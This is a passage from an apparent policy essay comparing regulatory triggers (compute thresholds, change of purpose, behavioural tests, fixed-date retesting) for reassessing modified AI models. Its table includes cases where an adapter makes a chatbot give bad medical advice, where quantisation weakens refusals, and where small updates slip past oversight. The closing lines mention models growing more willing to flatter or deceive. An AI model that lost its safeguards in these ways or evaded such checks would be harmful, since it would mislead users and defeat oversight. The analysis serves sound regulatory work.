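|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small adapter makes a chatbot give bad medical advice | Misses it | Misses it if the chatbot keeps its old purpose | Catches it if the tests ask about medicine | Same, but only at the next date |
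| Someone quantises a model and its refusals weaken | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the tests cover refusals | Same, but only at the next date |
| A firm uses an unchanged chatbot to rank job applicants | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it, since the answers to the old tests are the same | Misses it unless the tests change |
| Fifty small updates shift a model in one direction | Misses them | Misses them | Catches them if testers compare with the inspected version | Same, but only at the next date |
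| A company trains a model on trillions more tokens for the same use | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it if the tests show a difference | Same, but only at the next date |

Measured behaviour is the best trigger in the table, but it works only if somebody runs the tests first. A compute threshold needs only a record of the training job, and a change of purpose is often visible in a company's own plans. A rule based on behaviour alone would require every modifier to test every version, including the thousands of harmless ones, to find out whether a full assessment was needed. A less burdensome compromise would be a short standard test for every version that a company offers to the public, with a full assessment only if the results changed. The short test would not catch every fault, but it might catch the adapter in the first row, which the one-third rule would miss.

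Retesting on fixed dates requires no theory of which changes matter, so it also covers changes that nobody noticed or recorded. However, a change can go unchecked until the next test. Fixed dates also don't help when a version has no owner, since a hobbyist who uploads an adapter and loses interest will not test it again in six months.

These weaknesses suggest using the triggers together, as the Code of Practice does when it combines a change in the case for safety with a six-month limit. Even then, the duty has to fall on whoever holds the weights. For open models, the original developer may know how to test a derivative but not know that it exists, while whoever made the derivative may have neither the skill nor the legal obligation to test it.

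Lawmakers can sometimes avoid the problem by forbidding a result, whatever change produced it. The European Union's Omnibus does this by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI that generates child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers anyone who fine-tunes an image model for this purpose, however little compute they use. Providers of other systems must take reasonable and adequate measures if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. Those measures must withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them without significant technical modification, so developers do not have to build safeguards that survive every kind of retraining. This approach works because the forbidden output is easy to describe. A similar ban would be much harder to write for a chatbot that has become slightly more willing to flatter, deceive or give bad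 advice.
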